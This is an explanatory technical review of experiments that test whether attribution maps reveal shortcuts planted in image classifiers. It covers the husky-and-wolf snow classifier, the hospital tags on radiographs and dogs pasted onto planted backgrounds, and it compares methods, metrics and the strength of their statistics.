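# Can people detect planted shortcuts from attribution maps?

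## Shortcuts, attribution maps and how detection is tested

An image classifier trained on labelled examples can use any feature, or cue, that correlates with the labels, even one unrelated to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule based on an unrelated cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, for which the body of the car is a robust cue and the highway in the background is a spurious one. Ordinary training rewards the use of either cue, and so does ordinary testing, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs and have the same highways in them.

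Accuracy figures do not expose a shortcut, so people use attribution maps to look for one. An attribution map gives every pixel of an image, or every word of a text, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. People hope that someone who sees the asphalt highlighted instead of the car will realise that something has gone wrong.

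In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps can reveal shortcuts. They used a model that sorted radiographs of children's hands into five stages, from infancy to post-puberty. They pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto the training images of the pre-puberty class. The tag is the planted cue, and the shortcut is to classify any image with the tag as pre-puberty. A faithful map, one that reflects what the model uses, would highlight the tag.

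### Why researchers plant the cue

If an attribution map for a model already in use highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may rely on that corner, or the method may have highlighted it by mistake. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) examined maps without independent knowledge of what the model relied on. The maps for video clips of shots mostly highlighted the shooter and the net, and blurring the targeted region lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points more than the alteration in a second set of clips did. But the maps for three-point shots also highlighted the crowd to some extent, and the paper concedes that visual analysis cannot completely rule out a shortcut.

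Planting the cue supplies the answer key. The experimenter knows what the model had the chance to learn, and can verify that it did learn it by adding the cue to an image or taking it away. Adebayo and colleagues turn this into a number, the spurious score. They take images that have no tag and that the model does not assign to pre-puberty, paste the tag on, and count how many now move to pre-puberty:

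$$SC = P\big[\,\text{prediction with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue} \neq j\,\big]$$

where $j$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training. A model that scores above 0.85 counts as a shortcut model. A clean model must score below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.

Experimenters can also remove a planted cue to see whether the prediction changes. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted a marker in images of handwritten digits, and erasing it from one image changed the prediction from 0 to 7, the correct digit. Planting also lets experimenters vary how common the cue is. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raises the share of training images with the cue from 0% to 100% in eleven steps, so that the model can rely less and less on the real content. A sound attribution method should give that content smaller scores as the model's accuracy on images without the cue falls.

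A spurious score of 0.9 proves that the tag is enough to change most predictions, but not that the model ignores the bones whenever a tag is present. An "ideal" map with all its heat on the tag is therefore only an approximate answer key.

### Seven ways to compute a map

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a model gives to class $c$ on input $x$. The gradient map is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel,

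$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

and it measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the score. Many implementations drop the sign. Its best-known weakness is saturation: once the score has levelled off, a tiny change does nothing, and the gradient is 0 however much the prediction owes to that pixel.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

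$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and report little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, and the best noise level varied between images. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that the method smooths the gradient. It argues that the result is approximately the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives whose weight depends on the noise level $\sigma$. For a well-behaved function, both descriptions fit the same average, but the second shows the method's weakness more clearly, because changing the noise level changes the quantity that the map displays.

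Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ runs over the pixels. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) extends from single predictions to a whole dataset. The method's weakness is its baseline, which for images is usually all black, so the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ gives every black pixel a score of zero.

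Guided backpropagation changes the way the gradient travels back through the network. Most image networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. The ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative:

$$g_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[b > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[g_{\text{out}} > 0]\;g_{\text{out}},$$

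with $b$ the input of the unit, $g_{\text{out}}$ the gradient that arrives from above and $g_{\text{in}}$ the gradient that continues downward. The pictures come out crisp. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and the guided-backpropagation maps hardly reacted to the loss of the upper layers. A map like that tells a reader little about what those layers had learned.

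Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a stock of relevance and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In one common version each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ below it in proportion to what they fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is a weight and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still get different LRP maps. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair, with $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ as one network and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ as the other.

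Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, each of which is a coarse grid recording where in the image one learned detector responded. It belongs to the family of class activation maps, for which *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) gives the general form

$$M_c(x) = \phi\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c(x)\, A_k(x)\Big).$$

In Grad-CAM, the weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the class score over feature map $A_k$, and $\phi$ sets negative values to 0. The grid often has only 7 by 7 cells and is stretched to the size of the image, so a small tag and the wrist next to it may share a cell.

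LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into segments, switches off random subsets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the segments' scores. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues used 50 segments and 1,000 altered copies. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered copies may all stay in the flat part of the function, in which case LIME fails for the same reason as the gradient. Because LIME scores only whole segments, it also can't give a separate score to a cue such as a slight blur over the whole background.

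### A saturated score and an invisible cue

A function of two inputs is enough to make these methods disagree. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; 0.3x_1 + x_2),$$

where $x_1$ stands for a real feature of the bone and $x_2$ for the planted tag, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both present the sum is 1.3 and the output stops at 1. A tiny change to either input leaves it at 1, so both gradients are 0 and the gradient map is blank, although the tag alone would have produced the full score.

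Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) follow the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The output along this path is $1.3\alpha$ until $\alpha$ reaches $1/1.3$, about 0.77, and is flat afterwards. While the output rises, its slope is 0.3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the bone scores $0.3 \times 0.77 \approx 0.23$ and the tag scores 0.77. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

SmoothGrad does only a little better than the plain gradient. With noise of 15%, about 3% of the noisy copies fall below the plateau, or one or two in a batch of fifty, and the expected scores are roughly 0.01 for the bone and 0.03 for the tag. LIME's scores depend on how it alters the input. If it switches each feature fully on and off and weights the four outputs equally (0, 0.3, 1 and 1), the fit gives 0.15 to the bone and 0.85 to the tag. Integrated gradients gives a different split but the same ranking,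 and $f$ alone doesn't determine which split is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this in a similar case, calling the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients have their own blind spot. Take a black tag, let $x_2$ be the brightness of the patch where it sits (0 with the tag, 1 without), and let the model compute

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2).$$

For a tagged image, (1, 0), the output is 1. Without the tag it drops to 0, so the prediction depends entirely on the tag. With a black baseline, the tag's score is multiplied by its value minus its baseline value, $0 - 0$, so the tag scores 0 and $x_1$ receives the whole 1. The usual checks do not reveal the problem, because the scores add up to the output and the output at the baseline is 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The plain gradient, which was useless in the previous example, gives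 the tag a score of −1. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for every method that multiplies a map by the pixel values. If black is coded as 0, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

### Two models, two kinds of input

With a shortcut model, a clean model, and images with and without the cue, an experimenter has four maps to compare.

| | Image with the cue | Image without the cue |
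|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | The map should mark the cue | There is no cue to mark; only something odd elsewhere could raise suspicion |
| Clean model | The map should leave the cue alone; if it marks the cue, that is a false alarm | An ordinary map, for reference |

Researchers can compare large numbers of maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, given that randomly paired natural images score below 0.005.

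They derive three measures from the table. The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) compares the shortcut model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the shortcut model's maps with the clean model's maps on untagged images. Here a high value is bad, because the two models' maps then look alike. The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps on tagged images, and a variant, FAM-GT, compares the clean model's map with the ideal tag-only map. High values of both are bad, because the clean model's maps would then lead a reader to suspect a shortcut that does not exist.

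K-SSD measures whether maps help confirm a suspected cue, while CCM measures whether they help find an unknown one. An engineer who suspects the tag knows to pick tagged images, compute the map for the pre-puberty class and look at the corner where the tag sits. But she could test her suspicion more directly, without a map, by pasting the tag onto other images and watching the predictions. Maps could offer something that simple interventions cannot when the cue is unknown, because nobody can paste or erase a cue without knowing what it is.

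For that reason some studies use blinded reviewers, who do not know which shortcut might be present. CCM is a harsher test than blinding because it assumes that the inspected images lack the cue. A blinded reviewer who has never thought about tags may still be shown tagged images, where the map can highlight the tag. A bad result on CCM therefore leaves open whether a blinded reviewer would find the shortcut when the images happen to contain the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that most analyses of this kind go image by image, without a statistical test over the dataset, so the results depend a good deal on which images are inspected.

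### What a false alarm costs

Detection studies often report how many shortcuts a method catches, but an auditor checking many models needs to know how many of the flagged models really have one. In an invented example, 10% of 1,000 models have a shortcut. After looking at the attribution maps, the auditor flags 80% of the models with shortcuts. She also flags 40% of the clean models, because their maps show heat in suspicious places too.

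| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean models | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 440 flagged models, about 18%, have a shortcut. If she flagged 5% of the clean models instead of 40%, the figure would be 80 out of 125, or 64%, with no improvement at all in catching shortcuts. A detection rate without a false alarm rate beside it is therefore hard to use. *Which Modality Decides?* contains both: at one setting its method catches 81.0% of planted text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% of cases in the digit data and 6.7% in a set of chest X-rays with reports. (These are rates per prediction, not per model.)

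A false alarm does less harm when the auditor can check it. If the map highlights a tag, she can erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes. This is harder when the region has no clear boundary or the cue is something like texture. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that scores may drop after such an edit just because the network never saw anything like the edited image in training.

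### Where the noise comes from

A reader may miss a planted shortcut because the map fails to show it, because the map shows it amid so much else that nobody could tell, or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from a map that shows it clearly. Telling these apart requires knowing what makes maps vary when the model's reliance on the cue stays the same.

Some of the variation is in the gradient itself. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by a total amount too small for a human to notice, and the derivatives for a single pixel varied considerably along the way, although the model classified the image correctly throughout. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these values, for instance at the 99th percentile, the heatmap may be almost entirely black, so a display setting can determine whether a tag is visible.

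Training the same architecture on the same data can also produce different weights, depending on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP maps may then differ even if the two networks compute the same function. A clean model and a shortcut model come from separate training runs, so a difference between their maps means little until one knows how much the maps of two clean models differ.

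Attribution maps highlight conspicuous structure whether or not the model uses it. This is partly because some methods multiply their scores by the pixel values, so a sharp edge in the photograph can become a sharp edge in the map even if the underlying scores have none. Hospital tags and stripes have many sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues found attribution on tags in models they had verified to be clean.

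In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw maps from the same shortcut model disagreed widely on whether to recommend it for sale. Some would have sold it, though most of them had noticed that the maps highlighted areas they did not expect.

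## A husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, also tested whether LIME's explanations would reveal a shortcut to people. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 unaltered photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The real cue may therefore have been any bright area low in the picture, including snow. Ribeiro and colleagues report no test in which they added snow to a photograph or removed it, so "snow"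 is a good but approximate description of the cue the classifier used.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which display the segments that favour the predicted class and grey out the rest, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

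| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The group is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but chance is unlikely to explain the change in the second row. The paper doesn't say how many individuals changed their answer. In the least favourable case, 15 students started citing snow and 2 stopped, and a sign test on those 17 changes gives a p-value of about 0.002. Chance could more easily explain the fall in trust. If 7 students lost their trust and nobody gained any, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.016, but if all 10 lost it and 3 others gained it, the p-value is 0.09.

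### What the students could work out without LIME

Twelve of the 27 students had already named snow before they saw any explanation. They could have worked this out from the ten photographs, because the presence of snow matches all ten predictions, including the two errors, while the actual animal matches only eight. Students who have learned about spurious correlations in class are well placed to notice this, and 17 of the 27 did not trust the classifier even before they saw the explanations.

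Before seeing the explanations, the students who named snow had all speculated about other patterns too. Afterwards, almost everyone named snow, and with much more certainty. LIME revealed the cue to some students and helped others narrow down the patterns they already suspected.

Snow is also an easy cue to find this way because it fills whole segments of a photograph, has a familiar name, and is clearly not part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's segments can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Adebayo and colleagues later questioned how widely the husky result applies, using blinded reviewers and cues that included a faint blur.

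The experiment compared each student's answers before and after seeing the explanations, and the paper describes no control group that looked at the ten photographs a second time without them. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint that they had missed something. These effects seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from 12 to 25, but we can't tell from this experiment how much they contributed.

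No group saw a husky classifier without the shortcut either, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would report a shortcut that wasn't there. Such false alarms were possible, because LIME might have left some background visible for a clean model too, and the evaluators accepted "background" as a correct answer.

The paper does include a clean model in another experiment, which used text. Ribeiro and colleagues took a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism", partly by irrelevant words from the message headers, and trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new set of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages,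 with at most six words per explanation, and were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world. However, they knew they had to choose between two classifiers, whereas an auditor with a single model has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

### Learning to predict the model

A larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), tested people's understanding instead of asking about trust. It recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and divided them among three image tasks. One was a new version of the husky and wolf task, again with a biased Inception model that relied on the background.

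In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs, each with the model's prediction and, depending on their group, an attribution map. They then saw seven new photographs without maps and had to say how the model would classify each one. The study examples stayed on the screen, so the test didn't depend on memory. The model was right on half of the photographs, so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%.

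Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the answer of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the answer of a person who has studied the same examples without maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

The overall Utility score is, in practice, the average accuracy with maps across the three sessions divided by the average accuracy without them. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The formula doesn't use the image's true label, because the participant's job is to match the model's answers, including its mistakes.

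Each group was made up of different people, which removes the problem of the second look. Colin and colleagues also added a control group, which the 2016 experiment lacked. This group saw maps of the parts of a photograph that naturally catch the eye, computed without using the model. If any colourful overlay makes people pay more attention, this group should improve too.

| Husky and wolf task | Session 1 (%) | Session 2 (%) | Session 3 (%) | Utility |
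|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 0.95 |
| Gradient map | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 1.34 |

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient map by the pixel values. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how much the class score changes at each position. The patch here is a tenth of the image's size.

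Participants who saw maps from any of the six methods were more accurate on average than the group without explanations, but those who saw the control map were not. The improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients raised average accuracy from about 62% to 71%, but Colin and colleagues don't list it among the significant results. With about 30 people in each group, its absence from that list is weak evidence against the method, and the three-percentage-point gap between it and SmoothGrad is too small to show which is better.

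If every participant either discovered the background rule and copied the model perfectly, or guessed and scored 50%, the third-session results would imply that about a quarter discovered the rule without a map, just under half with integrated gradients, 56% with SmoothGrad and 68% with Grad-CAM. These estimates are rough because real participants will have fallen between those extremes, but they suggest that a sizeable minority missed a large, familiar cue even with the best maps.

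Those participants were also strictly screened, so less careful readers would probably have done worse. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who made a mistake in a practice session on using attribution maps, in a quiz about the instructions, or on a check question in any of the three sessions. That left about 240 people per task, or 723 in all.

### Leaves and foxes

In the second task, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that nobody can tell apart by outline, so participants had to notice finer features such as the veins or the margin. In the third, a standard network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The ranking of the methods changed considerably.

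| Utility score | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The gradient map went from joint last among the six methods on the huskies to joint first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the feature. When a model uses a whole background, the gradient map breaks it into scattered specks, and a reader may not realise they belong together. SmoothGrad joins some of the specks, while Grad-CAM and occlusion produce broad patches. Those patches are too coarse to show the veins of a leaf, where the gradient map's fine detail helps. The explanation is plausible and fits what each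 method computes, but Colin and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results.

SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit on both the huskies and the leaves, so Colin and colleagues call it the most useful of the six. Judging by the husky scores, though, someone who suspects a background shortcut would do better with Grad-CAM.

No method beat the group without explanations on the foxes. Grad-CAM came last, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The control scores also don't strongly support Colin and colleagues' inference that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group did slightly better on the leaves than the group without explanations.

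Their explanation for the fox result is that a map shows which regions the model used but not which properties of those regions. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. To test this, they cut out the regions that each method highlighted and measured how similar the regions from the two classes looked. The similarity scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. They propose that maps stop helping above a certain similarity. Their result for integrated gradients on the leaves fits this poorly, because the method helped people significantly even though the similarity was 0.411, higher than any of the fox scores.

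On this account, snow versus grass is an easy case because the highlighted regions look completely different in the two classes. Fel, one of the study's two lead authors, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones.

Later uses of the same test give reason for caution about the exact scores, which evidently depend a great deal on the photographs and the participants. *CRAFT* (2022) tested an explanation that shows people recurring image fragments, called concepts, along with their locations. It reports a higher score on the husky task than the best attribution method's 1.34. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 465 new participants and adapted datasets. The CRAFT explanations scored 0.89, worse than no explanation, and VisionLogic's own method scored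 1.25. Participants without explanations averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 62% in the 2022 study.

Geng and colleagues also object to the statistics. The tests that Colin and colleagues used assume roughly normal data, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in the new data it was heavily skewed. Geng and colleagues found no check of this assumption in earlier work and switched to tests that don't require normality. Grad-CAM's lead on the huskies would probably still be significant under such tests, but SmoothGrad's result, with a p-value of 0.034, might not be.

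### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues tested whether the most faithful maps were also the most useful. They measured faithfulness with the deletion score, a common metric. A program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map rates highest, and records how quickly the model's score for the class falls. The faster the score falls, the more faithful the map is considered to be.

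The deletion scores did not predict which methods helped people. On the huskies and the leaves, some of the least useful methods scored among the best, and the relationship between score and usefulness across methods was weak and possibly negative. The scores also did not explain why every method failed on the foxes. Two other faithfulness measures were no better at predicting usefulness.

This could mean that some maps are accurate but unreadable. A map of scattered specks may mark exactly the pixels that matter without helping a person understand the classifier. In that case, the failure lies with the reader or with the way the software draws the map. Colin and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how complex the maps were. On the huskies, the simplest maps were the most useful, but on the leaves the result was inconclusive.

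Alternatively, the deletion score may be a poor measure of faithfulness. Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and Colin and colleagues cite the criticism that this favours methods that use the same replacement internally. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the scores also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether one tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd method that outperformed the leading methods on existing measures. If a nonsensical map can get the best score, that score is hard to use as evidence about whether faithful maps help people.

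The finding is therefore about faithfulness scores, and it leaves open whether faithfulness itself matters. It probably does, since people could hardly have learned the background rule from a map that highlighted the animal in every photograph. The control map, which had no connection to the model, also suggests this, because the people who saw it learned nothing extra.

### Predicting a model and rejecting it

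A participant in the study by Colin and colleagues could score 100% by learning that snow means "wolf" and applying that rule, without ever thinking that something was wrong with the model. She had already read in the instructions that the AI was not perfect, and had taken a quiz to make sure she knew it. The model had misclassified half of the photographs she saw. By contrast, an auditor normally starts with a model that does well on its test data and has no particular reason to doubt it.

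People can reject a model without knowing what it does, and they can also recognise a shortcut but still trust the model. The 2016 counts include both cases. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason. Afterwards, three students still trusted the classifier but only two failed to name snow, so at least one recognised the snow and trusted it anyway.

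Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to an auditor's task because they asked students whether they trusted the model before asking how it worked. But the students had just seen the model make two errors in ten predictions, and the question about trust invited doubt. A student who distrusted any classifier with background in its explanation would have counted as a success, even though that student would have rejected a sound classifier just as readily.

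## Dogs and birds with planted backgrounds

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether a model was fit for use. Planted backgrounds were one of several defects in the study. They also measured how well maps from 15 attribution methods marked such backgrounds, but they used a different model from the one people judged.

For the measurements, the researchers trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using about 5,000 photographs of each. The photographs came with outlines of the animals, so the researchers could cut out every bird and paste it onto a sky, and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It labeled the skies as birds and the forests as dogs 97% of the time, and adding the matching animal did not raise that rate.

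The background alone is therefore enough for a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues do not report a test with swapped backgrounds, such as a bird in front of bamboo. Such a test would have shown whether the animal affects the prediction when the two cues conflict.

### Comparing the maps with a mask

The answer key was a mask $B$ with the value 1 for every background pixel and 0 for every pixel of the animal. A second, looser key weighted this mask by the method's own map $M$ of the same background without the animal:

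$$G_1 = B, \qquad G_2 = B \odot M(x_{\text{background}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps and each key over 190 images.

| Method | Plain mask $G_1$ | Weighted mask $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
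| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LRP, $\epsilon$ rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PatternNet | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |

VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps, whereas SmoothGrad takes their mean. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Kernel SHAP works like LIME but weights the altered copies so that the scores approximate Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing a payoff among players. Deconvnet, PatternNet and PatternAttribution change the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does.

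Adebayo and colleagues conclude from both columns that the maps identify the planted background. SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad don't fit that conclusion, because their maps hardly resemble the plain mask. This is probably because squaring pushes small scores towards zero, which leaves a nearly black map with a few bright points. Such a map looks nothing like a solid white background but very much like another nearly black map, which would explain the high scores in the second column.

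The weighted mask is a weak test for every method because it compares the method with itself. A program that only traced edges would draw the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, so it would score well without using any information about the network. Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the upper layers lose their trained weights, scores 0.82, almost the same as the gradient map.

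The plain mask avoids this problem, but it is hard to say how good a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is. Maps of pure random noise score about 0.000003, so beating them shows little. In another part of the study, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on ImageNet. The two gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 even though their rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated. Maps can therefore be moderately similar by this measure while differing in which pixels they rank as important. The study reports no scores for a clean bird and dog network on the same sky and bamboo pictures, which would be the obvious comparison. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues called measures such as SSIM ad hoc.

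The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a similar model with a planted correlation and ranked methods with its own faithfulness tests. The most promising method was a squared combination of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, although squaring made SmoothGrad's score on the plain mask much worse.

### Fifty-four quality testers

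The human study used a larger network, a ResNet-50, that sorted dogs into ten breeds. For the shortcut model, Adebayo and colleagues gave each breed its own background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. This network very probably learned the shortcut, since every training image had the planted background, but the evidence is weaker than for the bird and dog network because they describe no test on backgrounds alone.

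The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. After a short guide to the breeds, they saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. They could answer that some or all of the predicted breeds were wrong, that the breeds were correct, that the map highlighted the expected parts, or that it did not, or they could write their own reason.

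The maps were gradient maps, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The table shows the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

People rated the shortcut model about 1.5 points lower than the normal one with gradient maps and about 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Yet integrated gradients matched the plain mask best on the birds and dogs, so a close match evidently doesn't guarantee that people can use the maps. However, the two results come from different networks and images.

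Adebayo and colleagues tested the differences between methods with an analysis of variance for each model, followed by pairwise comparisons. For the shortcut model, ratings were significantly higher with integrated gradients than with SmoothGrad (p < 0.0001) or gradient maps (p = 0.0011). Ratings with SmoothGrad and gradient maps did not differ significantly (p = 0.137). For the normal model, ratings were significantly lower with integrated gradients than with either other method.

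The details of these tests are not entirely clear. The paper gives 2 and 54 degrees of freedom, but one of its p-values fits 2 and 159, which 162 separate ratings would give, three from each of the 54 participants. Each participant answered 21 questions, which also fits, because Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), lists seven model conditions, making 21 combinations with the three methods. If the tests did use 162 ratings, they treated three ratings by the same person as independent. That usually makes a comparison of this kind less sensitive, so the large differences would probably remain in a test that accounted for this.

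A more serious problem is that the study had no condition without maps. The images for the shortcut model contained the planted backgrounds, so participants may have become suspicious just from seeing a Newfoundland on sand dunes and a Saint Bernard at a waterfall. No one rated a normal model on those same images. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in ratings came from the maps, or how often a clean model's maps would have caused a false alarm.

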